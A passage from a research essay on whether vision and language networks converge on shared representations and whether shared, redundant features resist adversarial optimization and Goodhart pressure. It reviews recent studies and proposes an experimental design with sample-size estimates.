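Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues expected this to limit the agreement. The formula also applies only to observations that occur. A photograph with an added adversarial pattern would almost never appear in ordinary data, so the result hardly constrains how a network represents it.

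### Which parts held up

Later work found that some of the measured convergence came from the size of the networks. Some similarity measures give high scores to wide networks, which have many activations per layer, even when the networks are unrelated. Deep networks also score higher because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deep networks have more pairs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

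The correction mattered most for measures that compare all the similarities at once. For linear CKA, one of these measures, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbor lists it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

The surviving agreement extends beyond local structure, however. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also compared the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. More capable models shared more of these links, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links, which reflect how closely items are related, also had to match. This is weak reassurance about Goodhart's law, because an optimizer maximizes a number, and two models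 can agree on what resembles a cat without agreeing on how high each option should score.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued that 1,024 items are too few. In a small collection, two networks may match an item with the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

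Agreement between pictures and text stayed stable when the neighbor lists grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of all items. The image and text networks apparently share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100–250 words.

The retests partly disagree about whether better language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend had leveled off for recent models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found the trend again when they used better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a general-knowledge score and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still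 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Some pairs of vision and language models now had similarity scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these tests also used only 1,024 items, so they don't contradict the finding that the shared structure is coarse.

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Several similarity measures could distinguish a picture's real caption from a plainly wrong one, but they were not sensitive enough to detect captions that were wrong only in the details.

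Shared design may also explain some of the similarity between language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA score of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. CKA can give unrelated networks high scores, so these figures are hard to interpret on their own. Still, a high score between two trained models need not mean that both have learned the same facts about the world.

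### How much does a network accept as a cat?

Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a network that matches images to text, was more similar to language models than other vision models were, as one would expect given that it learned from captions. If this similarity made models more robust, CLIP should be relatively hard to fool.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined CLIP and a range of image classifiers. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. For a classifier, this is every image x for which

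p(class | x) > 0.9

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. To sample the cat manifold, Salvatore and colleagues start with random noise and repeatedly adjust every pixel in the direction that most raises the network's confidence in "cat". After each step, they return any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. They stop as soon as the confidence passes 90%, then repeat from new noise.

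They measure the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways. The first is the participation ratio. If λ1, λ2 and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others, then

participation ratio = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …)

Samples that vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 3. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

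The second measure uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In a set with d dimensions, the chance that the second distance is more than m times the first is 1/mᵈ, so the two distances are usually almost equal when d is large. This method underestimates large dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

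The table shows the participation ratios.

| Network | Dimensions of the image space | Network's manifold | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, ordinary descriptions | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

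The second method gave a dimension of at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 classifier and about 20 for the photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment". The standard classifier is 95% accurate on ordinary photographs, but it confidently accepts a vast number of images that look like noise to people.

CLIP did no better, despite its greater similarity to language models. Salvatore and colleagues gave it descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and, as a control, a string of random letters. The manifold for the random letters had about the same dimension as those for the real descriptions, and samples from all of them looked like noise, so CLIP's concept of a bedroom did not withstand this search.

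### Why a large manifold makes a network easy to fool

If the cat manifold extends in nearly every direction, almost any image is close to some point in it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a manifold in the shape of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, with d dimensions in a space of D. The average squared distance to it from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

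where R is a kind of average radius. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small, nearly the same as between two random images. It falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions.

The toy model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. The standard attack can change each color value by at most 8/255, so it can cover a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. In the toy model, even the full-dimensional ellipsoid would usually be farther away than that. Distances to the manifolds of real networks were often much shorter, falling toward zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds.

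Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. More robust classifiers tended to have lower-dimensional manifolds that were farther from random images. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same pattern. The search failed for two classifier-class pairs, both involving highly robust networks. The study left out classifiers that mask their gradients because sampling from them would have taken much more computation.

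In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, samples from the deer, dog and horse manifolds were recognizable. Those manifolds had participation ratios between 80 and 140. Samples from nearly all the higher-dimensional manifolds looked like noise, including those for every class in a network with a robust accuracy of 43%.

### Are photographs a fair standard?

Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks will stay easy to fool until their manifolds are about as small as people's. But they estimate the size of people's manifolds from photographs, and the set of cat photographs is much smaller than the set of images people would accept as a cat, which also includes drawings, blue cats, and cats seen through static.

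In the strict geometric sense, the set of cat pictures and the set of images the network accepts both have all 3,072 dimensions, because any pixel of a clear cat picture, or of an image well above the network's confidence threshold, can change slightly without removing the image from its set. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly a particular collection of samples is spread across directions, and the two collections come from different procedures. The cat pictures come from photographers who were photographing cats, whereas the search starts from noise and stops at the first image that qualifies.

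A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests how much noise can raise the participation ratio. If cat photographs have a ratio of 10 and each color value has a standard deviation of 0.25, blending every photograph half and half with random noise raises the ratio to about 54, though people would still recognize many of the cats. With one part photograph to three parts noise, the ratio is about 1,100, and most of the cats would probably be unrecognizable. A ratio of 250 is therefore not enough to show that a robust network accepts images that people would reject. The samples themselves are better evidence, since most don't look like anything recognizable.

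The fixed thresholds are also stricter for some networks than for others. Robust classifiers are typically only 60–70% confident about ordinary photographs they classify correctly, while standard ones are often at least 95% confident. A cutoff of 90% therefore excludes many real cats for a robust network but few for a standard one, which might account for part of the difference in dimension. For CLIP, the cutoff was a similarity score of 0.6, although a photograph of a cat typically scores only about 0.3 against a simple description, and noise scores 0.25. CLIP's "cat" manifold thus consists of images that score far higher than real cats do. These are the images an optimizer would find, but they poorly represent CLIP's ordinary concept of a cat.

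The comparison of 18 networks also doesn't show that lowering the dimension makes a network robust. The robust networks became robust through adversarial training, which may also have lowered the dimension. The sampling procedure is much like an attack that starts from noise, so it should also work less well on a network that resists attacks. Testing whether lower dimension causes robustness would require shrinking the manifolds without using adversarial examples and then measuring robust accuracy.

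### Larger image models

Larger models are harder to fool with some kinds of disturbance. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on pictures altered with geometric masks, added objects, blur and other corruptions, and changes of artistic style. They measured how often each model got an altered picture wrong after classifying the original correctly. On average, this failure rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data. These effects overlap because larger models also tended to have more training data.

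Careful data selection could make up for a lot of scale. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed 10.3% of the time, and models trained on about 155 times as much data nearly matched it. People did better still in a small test with the masks. Six volunteers stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while most of the models tested alongside them often got much worse.

Nobody had optimized these disturbances against a particular network, so they resemble natural noise more than an attack. Ordinary training offers little protection against optimized attacks. The standard ImageNet classifier that Salvatore and colleagues examined had a robust accuracy of 0%, no better than ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) had already found that pretraining a network on a large set of unaltered images did not improve its robustness.

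Size helps when networks are adversarially trained, but the gains are slow. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that larger networks did not become proportionately more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record.

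Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to these results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as their best network needed. They estimated that this would take 25,000 leading chips about 3,000 years.

They also showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network. From the answers, they estimated that people would correctly label about 90% of all attacked images, because roughly 10% of the attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit. For example, one altered horse no longer looked like a horse. Earlier studies had also found that images designed to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people.

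This is some of the best evidence that a concept can begin to resist optimization in the way defenders of natural abstractions hope. For those images, the optimizer succeeded partly by changing what the picture showed. But the human test was small, and the effect required adversarial training. The result also undermines the use of photographs as a fixed standard for human perception, since a small attack can sometimes change which category people see.

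### Larger language models

The pattern is similar for language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models across three orders of magnitude in size, mainly on tasks such as recognizing spam. Without special safety training, larger models were sometimes more robust to attacks than smaller ones, but not consistently. Accuracy on ordinary text was a poor guide to robustness, because it was similarly high for large and small models on most tasks.

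Adversarial training changed this. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, and that resistance often carried over better to new kinds of attack. But they needed enough extra computation per example to make the training less efficient overall. If attackers and defenders both doubled their computation, attackers gained ground at every size tested. This advantage shrank as models grew, however, so large enough models might eventually become harder to attack than to defend.

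Results for reward models are more directly relevant, since developers use these networks as proxies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models of different sizes, trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. The middle one was generally the hardest to fool, and one kind of attack worked better as the models got larger. In the earlier overoptimization experiments, however, answers lost less quality when they were optimized against larger reward models. Those optimizers mostly produced or selected fairly ordinary answers, whereas an attacker looks specifically for text that the reward model misjudges.

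Letting a model compute for longer before it answers doesn't necessarily make it harder to fool either. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that better performance on ordinary inputs did not necessarily mean better resistance to attacks. Extra computation could help a lot if training had taught the model to apply its security rules to unfamiliar inputs. Most of the models tested were fairly small.

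### What agreement on ordinary inputs predicts

Two models with similar neighbor lists on ordinary inputs will probably sort everyday things into the same broad categories. More similar language models also tend to do better on tests of knowledge, although Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation between similarity and performance on math problems.

Even on ordinary pictures, though, networks with similar activations can reach different classifications. When Klabunde and colleagues compared robust ImageNet networks, two of their measures of overall similarity gave higher scores for pictures the networks classified differently than for pictures they classified the same way.

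Robustness is even harder to infer, because the measures cover little of what a network can represent. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions contained most of the agreement between vision and language models, while the language models' activations had between 1,536 and 5,120. Suppose two vision models are identical, except that one has an extra activation that is zero for every photograph but becomes very large when a particular faint pattern appears. The models' neighbor lists for photographs will match perfectly, but an optimizer that can add the pattern will easily fool the model with the extra activation. This is another case of the average-case problem, because agreement on a collection of photographs is very weak evidence about inputs outside it.

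Agreement also doesn't rule out weaknesses that both models share, such as the fragile patterns that many image classifiers learn. If both models had the extra activation, they would agree about the altered images too.

The scaling results suggest that robustness comes mainly from training against attacks, and that size makes this training more effective. Similarity seems to be partly a by-product of this training, since it also made networks more alike internally, at least on ImageNet. There is much less evidence that networks become robust by becoming similar.

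This is still a weak test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The models in these studies mostly agree only coarsely, and a concept that two models share only roughly may not be the same concept. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably expect better results from features on which very different models agree in detail, including on strange inputs. CLIP and the standard classifiers show only that the agreement ordinary training has produced so far is not enough to make models hard to fool.

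## How could the question be tested directly?

A direct test has to optimize inputs against both shared and model-specific features and compare how badly each kind fails, because agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of agreement on strange ones. None of the experiments described so far did this. Two methods from vision research come close. One builds images that a network treats as equivalent to a given photograph, and the other builds images that two networks classify differently. With both methods, people then judge the images.

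### Images that one network treats as the same

In human vision, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same yellow. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the activations at one layer closely matched those produced by a natural photograph. Every later layer then matches too, so the network gives both images the same classification. If the network ignores only details that people also ignore, people should recognize the metamer.

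Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs in 16 categories. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's much better than chance, judged against a million random image pairs. People could usually recognize metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. In all ten standard networks tested, recognition fell at later layers and was close to random guessing (about 6% correct) by the last ones. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. Recognition also fell for networks trained without labels and for two speech-recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

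The researchers then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Most networks couldn't recognize a standard network's late-layer metamers either. Across 219 layers of visual networks and 144 layers of auditory ones, the better other networks recognized a layer's metamers, the better people did.

This correlation is encouraging for the convergence argument because it suggests that much of the mismatch with people comes from quirks of individual networks, which comparing networks would expose. Layer depth probably explains some of the correlation, since early-layer metamers resemble the original photograph and almost any observer can recognize them. But depth can't explain all of it, because adversarial training made late-layer metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognize.

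However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognizability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. An adversarial example alters the network's response through a change that people don't notice, whereas a bad metamer is unrecognizable to people even though the network responds to it as it does to the original image. An optimizer can exploit this second kind of failure to get a high score without staying close to any photograph, so robust accuracy alone is not enough to measure resistance to Goodhart pressure.

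In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) searched for metamers that matched several networks at once. The search took ten steps on each network in turn, for 40,000 steps in total. Other networks assigned the late-layer metamers to the intended class about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. The method worked for sets of convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters, but failed for ordinary transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other networks often misclassified.

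Matching several networks therefore seems to remove some of their individual quirks, as the convergence argument predicts. But Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks, which may share mistakes with the networks that produced the images. *MAME*, a newer method, uses human feedback in the search. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach from image networks to networks that process graphs.

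Metamers have two limitations as a test of Goodhart pressure. They match the activations of a whole layer, whereas a designer would usually optimize one feature. The search for a metamer also reproduces the activations of an ordinary photograph instead of pushing a feature as high as possible.

### Images that make networks disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, set models against each other. A controversial stimulus is an image that one model confidently assigns to class a and another to class b. For models A and B, its score is

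min{ pA(a), 1 − pA(b), pB(b), 1 − pB(a) }

where pA(a) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains class a. The score is high only if all four numbers are high. The search starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score.

The search works without the right answer, because if two models disagree, at least one is wrong. People need to judge only the finished image. But the search can't find mistakes that both models make, because they agree on those.

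Golan and colleagues compared nine models that recognize handwritten digits and seven that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with 90 human participants in all. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, so both classifiers were wrong. The models that best predicted people's judgments had learned what images are like as well as how to label them. On ordinary digits, though, the best of these models predicted people's answers worse than ordinary classifiers did, so a comparison on ordinary images would have favored the wrong models.

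In the latest version, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*). Their search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the results contained object-like shapes. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. For each of 1,008 images, ten people chose between the two classes the classifiers had disagreed about.

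Each classifier agreed with people only 48.6–51.3% of the time on images that targeted it, whereas the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85–87% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks, because the two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers. A person's choice must agree with exactly one of them, so the average for the four classifiers has to be 50%. One classifier could still have done much better than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that judged images as people do scored about 86%. In the real experiment, no classifier was consistently closer to people than the others.

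Results for classifiers that an image did not target are more informative. The same four agreed with people 65–72% of the time on images aimed at the other classifiers. Seventeen additional robust classifiers, none of them targeted, agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. Some of the errors were therefore specific to the targeted classifiers, and a second classifier would have caught many of them. But the 17 untargeted classifiers still agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other, and the more robust ones were no closer to people. The 17 also agreed with each other only 67% of the time, so they had not converged on a single nonhuman concept either.

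### Finding shared and model-specific features

A direct test has to start by sorting individual features by how many networks have them, which neither method does. A single neuron is the simplest candidate for a feature, but neuron 40 in one network has no natural counterpart in another. Networks can also store several concepts in overlapping groups of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activations accurately as a sum of as few patterns as possible from a long list. Many of these patterns each track one recognizable concept. A crosscoder does this for two or more networks at once, using a single list of features in which each feature has a separate pattern for each network. A feature is shared if its pattern is strong in every network, and model-specific if its pattern is close to zero in all but one.

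A feature can also look model-specific because the tool missed its counterpart in another network. Experimenters should therefore run the tool several times, then use a probe to try to recover each apparently model-specific feature from the other networks. If the probe succeeds, those networks contain the information, though perhaps in a different form.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a method that works for many networks at once. They measured how similarly each of 162 vision networks represented every pair of 22,248 photographs. They then broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, with a score for every photograph on each dimension. Two dimensions from different networks match if the same photographs score high on both. For every two networks, the researchers paired the dimensions to match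 as closely as possible, then averaged each dimension's match over the other 161 networks, correcting for chance.

The 8,100 resulting scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. A perfect match with every network would score 1, but separate runs of the method on a single network typically reached only 0.84. The most widely shared dimensions mostly tracked kinds of object, such as animals or food. Human raters could interpret nearly all of these, but they found no pattern in 78% of the least shared ones.

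The shared dimensions were also somewhat closer to human judgment. When people picked the odd one out of three pictures, the more widely shared half of a network's dimensions predicted the choice 42% of the time and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Further training to make networks' similarity judgments more like people's also made their dimensions more widely shared in eight of nine cases.

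Experimenters could start from this collection of features, but Mahner and colleagues didn't optimize anything against them. Each feature is just a list of scores for particular photographs, so experimenters would first have to train a probe to predict the score for new images from the network's activations.

Experimenters should also measure how much models share features on unusual images. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six models of face perception. Their early layers looked alike on randomly chosen faces but fell into distinct groups on faces selected to make the models disagree.

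### Scoring naturalness separately

Because similar training alone can make networks share a feature, the test needs a second measure, based on the conditions for a natural latent.

Let Λ be the feature and X1, …, Xn the observables, such as patches of an image or readings from separate sensors. Seeing Xi reduces the uncertainty about the feature from H(Λ) to H(Λ | Xi), and the difference is the mutual information I(Xi; Λ). Adding up the remaining uncertainty over all the observables gives

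total redundancy error = n × H(Λ) − [I(X1; Λ) + … + I(Xn; Λ)]

At a fixed entropy, every additional bit of summed mutual information removes one bit of redundancy error. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that the mediation error improves in the same way. For a feature that is a function of the observables, it equals

mediation error = C + H(Λ) − [I(X1; Λ) + … + I(Xn; Λ)]

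where C measures how strongly the observables depend on one another and is the same for every feature. Among features with equal entropy, the summed mutual information therefore ranks them on both conditions at once. Changing the entropy brings back the usual compromise between the two conditions.

A fair comparison requires features with equal entropy. A feature that is on in only 1% of images has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so with four patches its total redundancy error can't exceed about 0.32 bits, even if no patch reveals anything about it. Experimenters could avoid this problem by setting each feature's threshold so that the feature is on in exactly 10% of images, which gives every feature an entropy of 0.47 bits. If each of the four patches then provides 0.4 bits about one feature and 0.1 bits about another, the first is much more redundant, with a total error of about 0.28 bits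 compared with 1.48 bits for the second.

Experimenters can estimate the mutual information by training a predictor to guess the feature from one patch. A weak predictor makes a feature look less redundant than it is, so every feature should get the same kind of predictor and the same amount of training.

As the parity example showed, a feature can score high and still be easy to fake. Researchers can use the score to sort features into groups, but they have to optimize against the features to find out how well each one resists Goodhart pressure.

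### Four groups of features

Crossing the two properties gives four groups. The examples in the table are invented features that a network might use to recognize dogs.

| | Shared by many networks | Found in one network |
|---|---|---|
| **Redundant** | Fur that is visible all over the dog | An unusual mixture of fur texture and lighting, visible all over the dog |
| **Not redundant** | A photographer's mark in one corner of the dog pictures that every network learned from | A similar mark in pictures that only one network learned from |

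With all four groups, experimenters can compare redundant with non-redundant features at the same level of sharing, and shared with model-specific features at the same level of redundancy. If they compared only the top left group with the bottom right one, they couldn't tell which property had made the difference.

Some groups may be hard to fill. If only one feature in 50 is shared but not redundant, finding 85 of them means screening more than 4,000 features. Mahner and colleagues' collection of 8,100 would be large enough.

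Experimenters then give each feature a target, such as "the image contains a dog". They can calibrate the features on ordinary photographs by converting each feature's value into a probability that a dog is present. They then choose features with equally large errors on those photographs from the four groups, and check on new photographs that the errors still match. Without this check, they might select some features whose errors were small on the first set only by chance, which would be a small case of regressional Goodhart within the experiment.

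Many model-specific features won't correspond to anything people have a word for. A probe could combine several such features to predict the target, as long as the probes for the other groups use the same number of features.

Experimenters should then run the same search on every feature, with the same starting images, number of tries and limits on what the search can change. A mild version would pick the best of N generated images, and a stronger one would alter the images directly. After 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tries, experimenters would record the calibrated reading and the share of people who see a dog. These measurements give the gap between proxy and target that defines "resist better", and show whether the target is still improving.

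Experimenters could simply count an image as a failure if its calibrated reading is above 90% but most people see no dog in it. If the search never gets the reading above 90%, they should report that separately instead of counting the feature as robust.

Human judges are affordable. Reznik and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, and a session of about 20 minutes covered 168 of the test images. Testing 340 features at four levels of optimization would take 1,360 images, and ten judgments on each would cost a little over $300 at that rate.

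### An artificial world with a known answer

In real networks, experimenters can sort features into shared and specific ones, but they can't choose which features go in which group. Shared features may therefore differ from specific ones in many other ways, such as being easier to interpret. In an artificial world, experimenters can build the features themselves.

An experiment could train networks to report a hidden number z from a simulated scene that displays it on n dials. The experimenters would vary n from 1 to 27 and make every dial almost exact, so that adding dials barely improves ordinary accuracy. They would vary sharing by putting a particular arrangement of dials in every network's training scenes or in only one network's.

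An optimizer then tries to raise the network's reading. As in the earlier example of faked readings, it pays $5 a unit to raise z itself and $1 a unit to tamper with a single dial. It can also use a common cable to move every dial at once, at a price the experimenters choose.

If the network averages the dials and the optimizer can't reach the cable, the optimizer should switch to raising z once there are more than five dials. If the network relies on one dial, or if the cable costs less than $5 a unit, the optimizer will never switch, no matter how many dials there are.

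Ordinary training could easily produce a network that relies on one dial, so the experimenters should also test a hand-written program that averages all the dials. If that program resists tampering and the networks don't, the redundant dials offer protection that the networks didn't learn to use.

### What could distort the result?

A judge that shares the networks' mistakes would make shared features look safer than they are, as a gold reward model can do for its proxies. The judge would still catch many of the flaws in model-specific features, because it doesn't share those flaws, so the test would be biased in favor of natural abstractions.

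A judge with a different design would help somewhat, because the attacks in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* transferred less well to other designs. Feather and colleagues' correlation suggests that networks can usefully screen the images first. People should still make the final judgments, or at least judge enough images to measure the network's bias.

Some features could also look safe only because the attacks were weak. To check, experimenters could plant known flaws in some of the features, as Zhang and colleagues did in their retest of the multi-resolution classifier. The search should find the planted flaws about equally often in all four groups. If it finds them less often in redundant features, a lower failure rate for those features might only mean the search was worse at attacking them.

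Calibration puts features on the same scale only within their ordinary range. If a feature's value never exceeds 5 on ordinary photographs, nobody knows what probability a value of 50 should correspond to. Experimenters could therefore run the search twice, once with no limit on feature values and once with each feature capped at its highest value on those photographs. If a group of features does well only with the caps, its weakness is at values above them, and a designer could reduce the danger by capping the features.

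Shared training data can make an accidental pattern look universal. Many of the 162 networks that Mahner and colleagues compared had learned from ImageNet, so some of the features they share may reflect how its photographs were taken. A stricter test would be to train half of the networks on one collection of pictures and half on another, with no overlap, and count a feature as shared only if it appears in both halves. The training methods should also differ, since the fragile patterns studied by Li and colleagues often remained useful across architectures but not across training methods.

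### How many features would the test need?

Suppose 40% of natural features fail and 55% of the others do. The standard formula for the number of features needed in each of two groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170 features per group.

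The two-by-two design uses these features efficiently because each one counts in both comparisons. Four groups of 85 features, 340 in total, give 170 redundant features to compare with 170 non-redundant ones, and 170 shared features to compare with 170 specific ones.

Testing whether the two properties reinforce each other requires more features. Detecting that redundancy lowers the failure rate by 15 points more among shared features than among specific ones would take about 340 features in each of the four groups, or 1,360 in total. Small effects also require many features. Distinguishing a 40% failure rate from 45% takes about 1,530 on each side of the comparison.

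These figures assume that features fail independently. Features from the same network may fail together, for example because the whole network is easy to attack. If each network supplies ten features to a group and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 170 to about 320 features. Testing more images against each feature won't solve this, so it is better to take a few features from each of many networks.

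### Which results would count for and against the claim?

The strongest evidence for the claim would be that shared, redundant features fail least often and that their advantage grows as the number of tries increases from 100 to 10,000. People would have to judge the results, and the advantage would have to hold for networks trained on separate collections of pictures.

The separate comparisons would also help designers decide what to spend money on. If redundancy lowers the failure rate but sharing doesn't, adding independent sensors is a better investment than training more networks to compare. If only sharing helps, training more networks is the better investment, and theories based on natural latents would fail to explain what makes features robust.

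The claim would lose much of its support if all four groups failed equally often when matched for ordinary accuracy. Gao and colleagues suspected something similar about reward models. Even then, with 170 features on each side, a measured difference of zero would rule out only real differences larger than about 10 points.

An early advantage that disappears by 10,000 tries would also count against the claim, because the claim is about strong optimization. Shared features might even fail more often than specific ones. Crawford and colleagues found that larger attacks on image classifiers mostly exploit patterns that several networks use, so a strong search might succeed most often against the features that a designer had kept because they were shared.

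The hardest result to act on would be a failure rate of 80% for shared, redundant features and 95% for other features. Natural abstractions would then resist Goodhart pressure better, as the claim predicts, but would still be unsafe to optimize.
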